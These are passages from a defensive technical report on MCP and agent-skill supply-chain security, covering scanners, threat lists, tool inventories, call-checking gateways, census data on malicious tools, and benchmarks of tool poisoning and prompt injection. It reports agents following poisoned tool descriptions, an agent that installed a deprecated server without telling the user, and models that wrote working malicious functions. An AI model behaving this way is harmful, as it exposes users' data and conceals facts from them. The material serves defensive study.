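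Invariant Labs released toxic flow analysis as an early preview in its program MCP-scan and published no accuracy figures with it. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks called the technique promising but "still in its early stages" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), and in a later edition strongly encouraged teams working with agents to use it. This recommendation is a sign of practical interest, but the technique's errors still need to be measured.

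MCP-scan is now Agent Scan. According to Snyk's documentation, it reads the configuration files of agents installed on a computer, connects to their servers and retrieves the tool descriptions. It then produces an inventory and a report of suspected problems. A security team can run it regularly on employees' machines and collect the results centrally. This could find the calendar the employee connected, which a scan of the application's code would miss.

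Agent Scan has to start a local server to get its descriptions, and that server could be malicious. By default, Agent Scan asks for consent first when a person runs it, and Snyk recommends a sandbox for servers the user doesn't trust. Agent Scan also sends tool names, tool descriptions and skills to Snyk for analysis, so a company with confidential tools has to decide whether that is acceptable.

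### MCP-38 and MCPThreatHive

Threat models also need updating when someone discovers a new kind of attack. *MCP-38* lists 38 known threats to MCP systems. It examined each part of the protocol for possible attacks, compared the results with existing frameworks, and kept only threats that somebody had carried out in a laboratory or in practice. It then sorted them into five categories by the kind of defense they require. Ten of the 38 fall under OWASP's single supply chain category, so a reviewer could use the OWASP list to find the relevant area and *MCP-38* for the details.

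*MCP-38* also compares its list of 38 threats with what five security tools cover. It reports that the tools together cover at most 18, but its table contains only ten different threats. None of the tools covers prompt injection through outside content, which is how the helpdesk theft begins. The comparison doesn't measure how well the tools detect the threats they cover.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, built a program that looks for reports of new attacks. It collects material from web searches, security blogs, research papers and vulnerability databases. A language model discards items below a set level of relevance and matches the rest to the 38 threats. The program then produces descriptions of the threats, a graph of how they connect, suggested defenses and a risk score. The basic score is

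R = 0.35L + 0.30S + 0.20I + 0.15D

where L is the severity of the harm, S is the attack's success rate, I is how long its effects last, and D is how easy it is to carry out, each on a scale up to 1. Direct prompt injection gets R = 0.855. The program multiplies this by 1.2 because the attack works through the model's reasoning, then by 10, and caps the result at 10. Prompt injection therefore gets the maximum score. Companies can change the weights, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that these particular values are the right ones.

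Shen and colleagues tested the program on one known incident, the attack on GitHub's MCP server. They gave it a news article about the attack, and its classification matched the experts'. The article had already explained what happened, so the test doesn't show that the program could discover a new attack. The researchers say measuring its accuracy would require many more incidents.

They also describe the program as a source of threat intelligence, not a scanner of tool definitions or a monitor for running agents. Connecting the calendar to the helpdesk wouldn't by itself change any of the scores. A reviewer could use the program to learn that attackers had started hiding instructions in calendar replies, and then look for agents connected to a calendar.

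### Inventories of an agent's tools

That reviewer needs to know which agents have a calendar. Software companies already keep machine-readable lists of their programs' components, called software bills of materials. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an equivalent for agents. It would list the model, its instructions, its initial memory, the connected MCP servers and each server's permissions. The proposal is still a concept, with no agreed standard and no working prototype in the paper.

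*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) goes further and describes how to generate an inventory from an agent's skills and their dependencies. It lists each skill's name, version, content hash, declared permissions, origin and known vulnerabilities. The inventory uses an existing file format, so companies can load it into the programs they already use to track vulnerable software.

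A company can compare today's inventory with yesterday's to find out what needs reassessment, but the inventory may be wrong or incomplete. For example, an entry might list the permission to create calendar events without mentioning that the service emails them to guests. The hash would be correct, but a program searching for ways data could leak might miss the calendar.

### Changes outside the code

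Continuous TRAIL requires someone to consider the security implications of a significant change before developers merge it into the code. TITO also runs when a developer proposes a change. Both work well if developers choose the agent's tools. But the employee who connects a calendar changes a setting on their own computer or account, so there is no code for TITO to scan and no developer to answer questions about its security implications. The people who maintain the threat model may not hear about the change.

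What a company notices depends on where it looks:

| Change | Scan of each code change | Regular scan of employees' machines | Check of each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a tool into the application | Before release | Perhaps not, if the scan covers only servers and skills | At the first call |
| An employee connects a server | No | At the next scan | At the first call |
| An operator rewrites a tool's description | No | At the next scan, if the program kept the old text | Only if the checker also compares descriptions |
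| An operator changes the code on a remote server | No | No | Only if the calls or results look suspicious |
| A customer files a ticket with hidden instructions | No | No | If the checker recognizes them or blocks what follows |

The agent application could start a review whenever the toolset changes, because it has to load a new tool before the model can use it. An operator's code change is harder to catch. A company can ask suppliers to announce changes in advance, or require this by contract, but a malicious operator would be unlikely to comply.

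### The cost of frequent reviews

Better detection creates more work. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company has 500 users who each add one tool a month, and each review takes two hours:

500 × 1 × 2 = 1,000 hours a month

If one reviewer can spend 150 hours a month on this, the company needs almost seven reviewers. The figure doesn't include updates to existing tools.

Reassessment takes less time if many employees choose the same tools. If the 500 additions involve only 50 different tools, the company could describe all 50 in 100 hours and let software run the flag test on each employee's toolset. It would still have to review the combinations that fail. A reused description also won't answer every question, since an assistant that reads tickets from strangers carries different risks from one that reads only internal memos.

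Language models can also save time by drafting the threat model. At GitLab, an AI agent interviews a feature's developers, then drafts a data flow diagram and a list of threats. It can also add threats to an existing threat model when someone adds a function. The developers must check each threat, remove false ones and look for any the agent missed. The security team then reviews the result. GitLab keeps both human reviews because it considers threats hard to identify through automation alone.

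### The time between a change and its review

An agent can use a new tool within seconds, while the review may take days. The period of exposure is

time until detection + time in the queue + time for the review

Suppose the employee connects the calendar at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the company scans its computers at midnight. A reviewer starts on the case at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and needs two hours. By the end of the review, the calendar has been available for 15 + 33 + 2 = 50 hours, and an attacker needs only one successful ticket in that time.

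The company could avoid this by blocking the calendar until the review is done. It would then have the same queue as a company with a fixed toolset, and employees would have the same reasons to get around it. Alternatively, it could let the employee use the calendar provisionally under a limit, such as no guests from outside the company, while the reviewer decides whether to lift the limit.

### Checking each tool call

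Supporters of reassessment can shorten the interval between reassessments further by checking every tool call just before it runs. According to the Ecosyste.ms directory entry *mcp-scan*, an earlier version of Agent Scan could watch MCP connections in real time, restrict the flow of data, and look for personal information and prompt injection.

For the helpdesk, a gateway (a program that all tool calls must pass through) could do this:

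1. It checks whether the tool is in the inventory and whether its definition has changed.
2. It looks up what the assistant has already read in this session.
3. It allows the call, refuses it, or asks the employee.
4. It records the call, its arguments and the decision in a log.
5. If a reviewer later finds a problem with the tool, an administrator withdraws it for all users through the gateway.

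When the attacker's ticket leads the model to call `create_event`, the gateway has tracked that the assistant just read a ticket and a customer's record, so it blocks an invitation to an outside address. If the employee books a team lunch at the start of the day, before the assistant has read anything, the gateway allows it. The gateway can therefore permit some uses of a toolset that, as a whole, would fail the flag test.

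CaMeL and FIDES also check each call, so the second and third views overlap. Operators of a monitoring gateway can use looser rules and change them as they learn about new attacks, but they can't offer the same guarantee as CaMeL and FIDES.

The log makes later reassessment much more useful. *MCP-38* warns that MCP has no built-in audit trail and recommends recording all tool calls in storage that an attacker can't alter. If the company learns on Friday that the calendar provider was breached on Tuesday, it can check the log to see which customers' details the assistant sent there in between. Without a log, it might have to assume that every customer's details were exposed.

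Call checks have their own weaknesses. A gateway can inspect the data going to a remote server but can't track what the server's operator does with it. It also misses actions that don't pass through it, such as commands the agent runs directly on the computer. The log contains private data too, which makes it another target for attackers. Huang includes leaks through logs and monitoring systems among MAESTRO's threats.

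Recognizing a bad call is also difficult. One Microsoft toolkit for agents has a gateway for tool calls and a kill switch, but Microsoft acknowledges several gaps. The toolkit detects prompt injection by matching six groups of text patterns and can't analyze meaning, so an attacker might get past it by rephrasing an instruction. Developers also have to turn this detection on themselves. A separate check that runs after an action never blocks anything.

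Withdrawing a tool stops only later calls. If the gateway lets the attacker's invitation through, an administrator can disable the calendar a minute later, but the attacker will already have the customer's record. A mistaken event in an employee's own calendar, though, is easy to delete. The company could therefore require a completed review before employees use tools whose effects it can't undo, and let them use other tools provisionally as long as the whole toolset still passes the flag test.

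## How often do tools change or arrive harmful?

Pinning can block a harmful change to a tool, but it preserves any harm already present at approval. How much a fixed toolset helps therefore depends partly on whether harmful tools are usually harmful from the start or become harmful later.

How often tools arrive harmful also matters to a team that reassesses at every change, because a change alert won't help with a tool that was malicious from the start. It matters less for limits that apply to every tool from the first call.

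### The Plug and Pray figures

OX Security, a company that sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for a report called *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the components came from npm and PyPI (the main public catalogues of JavaScript and Python packages), MCP servers and agent skills. The figure that matters most for pinning is that 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed, which left no clean version for comparison. But the report's percentages refer to different groups, and the magazine's summary doesn't define all of them:

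| Finding | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 22% had prompt injection or tool poisoning | MCP servers that OX flagged |
| 16% ran code during installation or import | MCP servers that OX flagged |
| 26% and 0% for the same two findings | Skills, presumably flagged ones |
| 44% told agents to send data out | Skills, presumably flagged ones |
| 70% had a source owner that OX could find, against 93% for npm packages | MCP servers, either all or only flagged ones |
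| 67% ran on infrastructure the publisher controls | Apparently MCP servers, either all or only flagged ones |
| 82% were malicious in the first observed version | Not stated |

The 82% is presumably a share of the components OX judged malicious, in either one ecosystem or all four. It can't be a share of everything OX analysed, because about 445,000 components would then be malicious. The summary also doesn't give the number of flagged components, so its figures describe harmful tools but not how likely a company is to encounter one.

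The 82% probably also overstates how many tools arrive harmful. The first version OX observed isn't necessarily the first one published, so a tool that turned malicious before OX observed it would count as malicious from the start. Four months of observation could also miss an attacker who leaves a tool clean for a year. And if a publisher changes the code on its own machines, outsiders may not see a new version.

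Taken at face value, the figure means that pinning could have stopped at most 18 of every 100 malicious tools. However, companies with a fixed toolset also review tools before they approve them. Suppose reviewers reject a share r of the 82 tools that arrive harmful. They have no reason to reject the other 18, which are still clean. Among the malicious tools that get through, the share that turns harmful later is

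18 / (18 + 82(1 − r))

| Harmful arrivals that reviewers reject | Share of approved malicious tools that turn harmful later |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

If reviewers catch more than 78% of the tools that are harmful on arrival, most of the malicious tools they approve are ones that turn harmful later. Good review therefore makes pinning more valuable, even if most malicious tools start out malicious.

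Counting tools also leaves out how many people use each one. A tool that turns harmful after a year may already have thousands of users. Even without any review, the 18 tools would affect more users than the other 82 if they averaged more than 82/18 ≈ 4.6 times as many users per tool.

### How common are harmful servers?

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official MCP registry as it stood in August 2026. It listed 21,643 servers. Source code was available for 14,353 of them, and a scanner searched it for eight kinds of weakness. The scanner found no tool poisoning at all. When a search of n servers finds nothing, the upper end of the 95% interval used in the study is

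3.84 / (n + 3.84)

which gives 0.027% for 14,353 servers.

This limit is probably too low. The scanner looked for poisoning only in tool definitions it could extract from the code, and it found those in just 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. If each repository holds about one server, the formula then gives a limit of 0.09%, or about 20 servers in the whole registry. The scanner also matched fixed text patterns, so it would miss a disguised instruction. A repository doesn't always contain the code that a remote server runs, as an OX researcher points out in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

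Kraishan's zero and OX's 22% can both be right, because OX's figure is a share of only the servers it flagged. If OX had flagged 50 of 10,000 servers, 22% would be 11 servers, or about one in 900 of the total. The two studies also used different collections and different ways of detecting an attack.

Most of the weaknesses Kraishan found were careless and not malicious. The commonest, in 9.57% of the scanned servers, was a network connection open to anyone without a login. Kraishan then checked a sample of 294 warnings by hand and multiplied each raw rate by the share of warnings that proved correct. For command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, only 7 of 42 warnings were correct:

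1.06% × 7/42 ≈ 0.18%

The same correction reduced the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

Other censuses report very different rates, probably in large part because they use different scanners. Kraishan cites one study that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or about 1.2%. *Rethinking MCP Security* (July 2026) reports that existing scanners label 96.89% of servers as risky, and concludes that these warnings are unreliable. Schipper discusses that result in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) and reports that his own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

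None of these percentages measures how many tools are malicious. If an attacker finds a weakness in a carelessly built server, the server can do harm that its operator never intended.

### How often do tools change?

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days from the end of April 2026. In a typical group of servers, 11.9% had their registry entry changed at least once within 30 days. Three quarters of the servers had no changes during the study, while the 5% with the most changes accounted for 61% of the total.

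It is easy to overestimate how many servers change. On a median day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every change struck a server at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

This is three times the share Bharti measured, because the same servers changed repeatedly. A company with a fixed toolset could therefore have few changes to review or very many, depending on whether it uses a few of those servers.

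New servers changed most often. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A company could avoid many of these changes by waiting a couple of months before approving a new server, which would also give other people time to discover a malicious one.

Watching only the servers that changed most in the past would save work but miss most changes. When Bharti selected the 5% of servers with the most earlier changes, that group included only about a fifth of the known servers that later changed their descriptions. Bharti recommends rechecking a server as soon as the hash of its description changes, and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue to catch the rest.

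Kraishan compared published versions and found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or web addresses. Most servers had only one version, so these make up 21% of the registry. Many of the changes may be trivial, since a reworded description counts. More seriously, 370 servers kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but a client can't tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover.

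Registry entries don't contain tool definitions, so neither study could detect a rug pull that didn't change the entry. The description Bharti tracked summarizes the whole server in at most 100 characters. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of how well tool descriptions match their code, also used a single snapshot and left changes over time to later research.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools that servers originally offered with those in their latest versions, and found that 32.5% had changed and 22.1% were deprecated. More than half of the original tools were therefore out of date, not counting newly added ones. The benchmark tests how well agents cope with changing tools, and its figures don't separate harmful changes from ordinary maintenance.

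A tool's behaviour can also change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to 16 servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers from the 22nd day onward, although every server still reported its original version. The researchers excluded three other tools whose answers changed because of the test setup, including one that listed folders on the testing machine. The sample is too small to estimate a general rate, and a different answer isn't necessarily harmful.

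A server can change even when a company believes it has pinned the version. In Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026), James Lagermann of the security company Corelight describes a server whose configuration named one exact release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the outside packages its code relies on. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles cryptography. The launcher fixed the server's own version but fetched fresh dependencies whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

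Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them could bring in new dependencies in the same way. The sample isn't random, so the share among all servers could be quite different. Still, an assessor who sees an exact version number in a configuration file shouldn't assume that the code will stay the same.

Corelight also showed that a complete pin works. It froze five servers along with their dependencies and started them 457 times over two weeks, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. But when the team froze one server, 40 of its packages, including some important for security, were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

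### Tools that were harmful on arrival

The clearest examples come from ClawHub, the marketplace for skills used by the personal assistant OpenClaw. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills there. *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (Intelligibberish, 2026) says the marketplace had 2,857 skills at the time, which would make 11.9% of them malicious. It also says that within three weeks the number of malicious skills rose to 824, but the marketplace grew to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell below 8%. Neither percentage supports that article's opening claim that one in five skills was malicious.

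These rates are a poor guide to attackers in general, because 335 of the 341 malicious skills seem to have come from a single campaign. Without it, the rate would have been about 0.2%. A marketplace that looks safe in one month's census can therefore contain many malicious skills the next month if a single group targets it.

Acronis, which also sells security software, later identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that posed as useful programs. They installed trojans, cryptocurrency miners and information-stealing software, as Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports.

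Broader counts of unsafe skills include mistakes as well as attacks. Snyk found at least one flaw in 36.8% of the skills it scanned and a critical flaw in 13.4% (534 skills), but the critical flaws included passwords and keys that honest developers had left exposed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) likewise uses scanners that look for both malicious and merely vulnerable behaviour.

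Malicious copies of popular skills are harder to spot than strange new ones. In November 2026 the company AIR Security described a campaign called TrojanPony, in which attackers copied well-known skills for Claude Code and advertised them as improved versions. The copies still did what the originals did, so users had little reason to be suspicious. By 26 November, according to IT之家's *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, the researchers had linked 487 code repositories to the campaign:

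- 413 surviving copies of malicious skills
- 51 connected with a fake version of a computer game
- 20 that belonged to legitimate developers whose repositories the attackers had broken into
- three fraudulent desktop applications

Most of the repositories held tools that were harmful from the start, not tools that became harmful later. But many of the 413 may be copies of the same few skills, and repository counts don't show how many people installed their contents. One of the 20 legitimate projects could have had more users than hundreds of copies combined.

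### Tools that turned harmful later

Developers who already trusted one of those 20 projects could return to a clean version. So could users of postmark-mcp, the unofficial Postmark server that began copying email to an attacker after an update in September 2025. Even a thorough review before that update could not have found the malicious code, because it had not been added yet.

Attackers can also plan the change from the start. Zenity, which sells security for agents, found that attackers had cloned skills and only later added code to steal credentials. These clones would have looked harmless in a census taken before the change. One family of them reached 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The number of victims is probably lower, since one person can download a skill several times and some downloads may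 predate the malicious code.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Vercel and GitHub, which hosted the malicious skills and repositories, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. But removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove the copies on users' machines. A company needs an inventory to find those copies, and someone has to delete them by hand. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

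Some tools could become harmful even if their original operators do nothing. In its study of 15,465 public servers, OX found six that used expired web domains. The Hacker News reports that anyone could register one of these domains for $4 to $12 a year and receive requests from every agent still connected to it. An allowlist based on web addresses would still permit connections to the domain under its new owner. Six is a small number among 5,095 different hosts, and the article doesn't describe an actual takeover.

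Tools can also become harmful through their dependencies. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading program, infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. Help Net Security notes that a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours. A launcher that fetches new packages every couple of days could download one in that time, and a weekly scan of registries could miss it entirely.

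### Tools that the agent added itself

In the cases so far, a person or a company had chosen the tool, but in October 2026 Forever Security reported that a planted instruction file had led a coding agent to register a malicious server in its own settings. Pinning the server to an approved version wouldn't have helped, since nobody had approved an earlier version. An allowlist could have blocked the server, provided the agent couldn't edit the list too.

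An agent can also choose a bad server without any attacker being involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent apparently took the server's name from its training data. In one session, the agent looked up the package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

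Glow Labs looked only at sessions where agents made this mistake, so the 98% doesn't measure how often they make it. Downloads give a rough idea of how widely people still use these servers. The deprecated packages Glow Labs counted had more than 17.3 million downloads between July 2025 and the report in November 2026, though automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the abandoned servers. In the worst, a prompt injection can make a server meant for web browsing run any command on the user's machine. Nobody has reported an attack using these flaws, but the maintainers don't plan to fix them. These servers are dangerous partly because they don't change, so an alert triggered by a new version would never go off. An assessor should therefore record whether anyone still maintains a tool, as well as which version is running.

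### How often do approved tools turn harmful?

None of these sources measures how often an approved tool turns harmful, which a company would need to know to decide how much effort to spend reviewing updates. Kraishan and Bharti counted changes to registry entries, and *MCPEvol-Bench* counted changes to tools. The incident reports describe harmful changes but don't include the number of harmless ones over the same period.

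Suppose a company uses 200 servers and they change at the rate Bharti measured for registry entries. About 24 would change each month, or 288 a year. If each review takes two hours, reviewing every change would take 48 hours a month. If one change in 100 is harmful, the reviewers would see about three harmful changes a year, and the work would be easy to justify. If one in 10,000 is harmful, they would see one about every 35 years, and the company might do better to limit what its tools can do. The published counts don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

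A study could measure how often tools change or arrive harmful by following a large group of servers for a year or more, saving their full tool definitions every day, and having people examine each change. It should weight the results by number of users and include servers that disappear, since a registry may remove a malicious one. For remote servers, the researchers would also have to send test requests regularly, because they can't inspect the code. They could still miss an operator who behaves well during tests and attacks only selected customers.

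Public studies also leave out private servers, such as the `book_callback` server that the helpdesk company wrote for itself. A company is unlikely to attack its own staff, so very few of these servers should be malicious on arrival. Their code can still change when a developer adds a feature or an attacker takes over a dependency. For a company that mostly uses its own servers, later changes are probably a larger share of the risk than one would infer from OX's 82%, and pinning the code and its dependencies is more useful.

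## Can review recognise a harmful tool?

Approving a tool and reassessing it after a change both depend on a language model, a scanner or a person recognising that the tool is harmful. Limits applied to every tool depend much less on that recognition.

### Do models notice poisoned descriptions?

Models rarely recognised harmful tools in 2025. MCPTox, a benchmark from that year, tested 20 models on 1,312 malicious cases, using 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, following the attacker in 72.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. At least 27% of attacks failed on each model, so most of those failures can't have been refusals.

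Some newer models do far better. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios. Each test connected the agent to an honest server and a malicious one, and a separate program recorded whether data reached the attacker. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of tests on Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% on Amazon Nova Pro. MCPTox used different attacks and scoring, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress exactly.

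Claude Opus 4.8 fell for 8 of 530 attacks and issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. Most of the other attacks apparently failed without such a refusal, which protects the user but doesn't alert a reviewer to the hostile tool. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack as prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

Shaikh and Montaruli also tested whether the software around the model helps prevent attacks. They ran the models through 12 frameworks (libraries for building agents), including the plain OpenAI interface as a baseline. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of all tests. No framework had a deliberate defense against tool poisoning, so this is an average for unprotected agents, with no protected group for comparison. Nine frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%, a spread that chance could easily produce.

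Two frameworks did better by accident, through restrictions that don't require anyone to recognise an attack. Pydantic AI rejects a second tool with the same name as an existing one, and its rate was 16.6%. AG2 restricts how its agents execute tools, and its rate was 4.6%.

Huang and colleagues, at the New York Institute of Technology, compared finished products instead. In November 2025 they tried four poisoned tools on seven MCP clients. The tools contained instructions for the agent to read private files, log the user's activity, create a disguised link, or download and run a script. In the 28 tests, the clients stopped 16 attacks completely and seven partly, and five succeeded. All four attacks worked on Cursor. Langflow stopped one completely, and the other five clients stopped three each.

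Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their design doesn't fully support this, because Cursor ran on its default mix of models while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several of the blocked attacks failed because the model refused, and five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions. Two clients passed the link test only because a text terminal can't hide a link's address.

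Shaikh and Montaruli used the same models in every framework, which better separates the model's influence from that of the software around it. They attribute the resistance they saw to the models. But finished clients add their own instructions, approval screens and file restrictions, so they could still differ more than frameworks do. Their makers have also had a year to update the clients since Huang and colleagues tested them.

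### What a laboratory attack rate counts

Shaikh and Montaruli counted 2,113 successful attacks, but most of them stopped short of a theft:

| Strongest evidence in the test | Share of successful attacks | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called the attacker's tool | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The attacker's machine received a connection | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The attacker received a secret | 12.1% | 2.8% |

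An assessor worried about data theft might therefore use 2.8%, while one who wants to know how often the model follows an attacker's instructions would use 22.9%. A call to the attacker's tool can be harmful even if no data is stolen, for example if the tool deletes something.

Scoring mistakes can distort a rate even more. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored the same recorded runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when the scorer counted any use of the attacker's chosen tool, but 1.2% when it also checked what the agent had sent to the tool. Another fault removed 91% of the attacks before they reached the agent but still counted them as attempts, which would make an agent look safer than it is.

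Even if scored correctly, the 22.9% rate applies only once a malicious server is connected, which may be rare in practice. Shaikh and Montaruli had already connected the server, whereas a company would first have to install one. The company's controls might then block the data, or an employee might stop the call. The rate is also an average over the 18 models in the study, and no company runs that mixture.

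On the other hand, a deployed agent may meet the same poisoned description in every session. If each session carried an independent 0.4% risk, the chance of at least one success in 100 sessions would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Sessions aren't independent, because a model that resists a particular attack once will probably resist it again. But an attacker can rewrite the tool's description after a failure. Ma and colleagues did this and got past a filter that had stopped every fixed attack.

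### Tools that change during a session

The model has even less information for judging a tool when an attacker replaces it and keeps its name. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested this in June with web pages that offer tools to a visiting agent. They assumed that the attacker controlled an outside script on the page, such as an advertising component. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and had four tasks: saving an article, sending a sales report, checking out of a shop and updating a driver.

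| What the attacker's script did | Task data reached the attacker | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a legitimate tool under the same name | 94% | 18% |
| Registered a false tool before the real one | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool whose description made it sound like a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Buried such an instruction in a 1,203-word description | 36% | 85% |
| Combined a false tool with a persuasive description | 61% | 85% |

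Newer models resisted attacks better only when the tool's description contained something suspicious. The "required step" description succeeded in 74% of runs with the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 59% for the newer models. False tools registered first succeeded every time with both generations. The very long description never worked on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked on Gemini in 72% of runs.

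Lee and colleagues warn against relying on the low completion rates for replaced tools to alert users, because a more careful attacker could return believable results and let the agent finish.

The replacement worked every time when it was made before the agent started, but never at three later points. This is hard to reconcile with the 94% success rate in the main experiment, where the replacement came after the agent had started, so it would be unwise to treat late changes as harmless. The effect of the read-only hint, which marks a tool as making no changes, also depended heavily on the setup. When the false tool was called `audit_logger`, adding the hint alone made the attack succeed in 87% of runs, compared with 6% in a broader test with other tools.

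Lee and colleagues then added two simple limits. One rejected any tool that reused an existing tool's name but came from a different source, and the other restricted which data fields a third party's tool could receive. When the limit matched the attack, no data reached the attacker, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, so the limits did not depend on the model identifying it as malicious.

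This result favours the second view, but it comes from a small test. Lee and colleagues enforced the limits in their own test program and didn't try attacks designed to get around them. They also used a software substitute for WebMCP instead of Chrome's built-in version.

### Harmful code that the model never reads

A model can't recognise an attack that never enters its context. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with harmless tools, then released updates that disclosed test credentials, made unauthorised requests to outside services or changed local files. The tools' names, descriptions and normal results stayed the same. Across seven agent programs, including Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the attack succeeded in 97.6% of runs, and the agents completed 95.9% of their legitimate tasks.

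The success rate is unsurprising. The code ran with permissions the user had already given the tool, so no persuasion was needed. A company that pinned the code could have held back the update, but Kan and colleagues point out that an integrity check shows only that code has changed. Someone still has to decide whether the change is harmful.

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether scanners can make that decision. They had language models write 13 kinds of harmful function, such as ones that send files away, delete records or waste computing power. A program ran each function to confirm that it worked and rejected any that were too similar to earlier ones. Despite their safety training, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro produced working examples for 1.6 to 3.3 cents each.

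The researchers made 1,300 tools that did nothing but harm. They also hid harmful functions in 5,727 real tools from public catalogues. When they ran 130 of these altered tools by hand, every one did both its advertised job and the harm. For comparison, they kept 4,846 unaltered tools from 1,147 repositories.

### How well scanners do

The averages below combine results for the 13 kinds of harm and the categories of ordinary tools. VirusTotal scanned only a sample of 1,300 altered tools.

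| Scanner | Method | Altered tools it missed | Harmless repositories it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus programs | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | Matches patterns in code | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | Matches patterns in code | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | A language model reviews code and descriptions | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | A language model reviews code and descriptions | 63% | 0.6% |
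| AntGroup MCPScan | A language model reviews code and descriptions | 63% | 36% |
| All six together | Flags a tool if any scanner does | 8% | 66% |

**Text matching** takes little compute, but the words and code patterns it looks for also occur in harmless tools. Bandit found most of the altered tools partly because it flagged most repositories of any kind. Shaikh and Montaruli tried the same approach on tool descriptions, and their scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. A scanner that reads only descriptions can't find harm that exists only in the code.

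**Model-based review** varied greatly in quality. Tencent's scanner flagged 37% of the altered tools and 38% of the harmless repositories, so in this test its warnings were almost no help in telling them apart. AntGroup's did no better. Cisco's scanner missed as many harmful tools but raised hardly any false alarms. For data theft, it missed only 14% of the altered tools that sent their input to an outside address, much better than its average, but it found none of those that inserted false database records.

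The combined scanner's overall accuracy was 81.4%. About 86% of the test cases were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have been more accurate. To check whether the supposed false alarms were real attacks, two members of Hu's team examined 200 flagged tools from the harmless set and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

**Running the tool** can reveal what its code and description hide. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, describe a program that works like this:

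1. It places unique marker values in files, settings and the inputs for the tool.
2. It starts the server and calls tools that appear safe to test.
3. It searches the results that a model would read for those markers, including versions in a few simple encodings.
4. It records any attempts to contact outside machines that it can observe.

If a marker from a private file turns up in a tool's result, the tool has exposed data from that file. In a controlled test, the scanner found 16 of 18 expected problems. Both misses were programs that contacted an outside server without showing it in their output. The scanner raised no false alarms on 12 harmless subjects, but this is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 22% would still raise none about one time in 20.

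Real servers were harder to test, and only 35 of 91 repositories ran far enough for a scan, mostly because of problems building or starting the others. Tan and colleagues later found markers in the results of 12 repositories, but a marker doesn't prove a vulnerability. One server had only repeated an invalid input in its error message.

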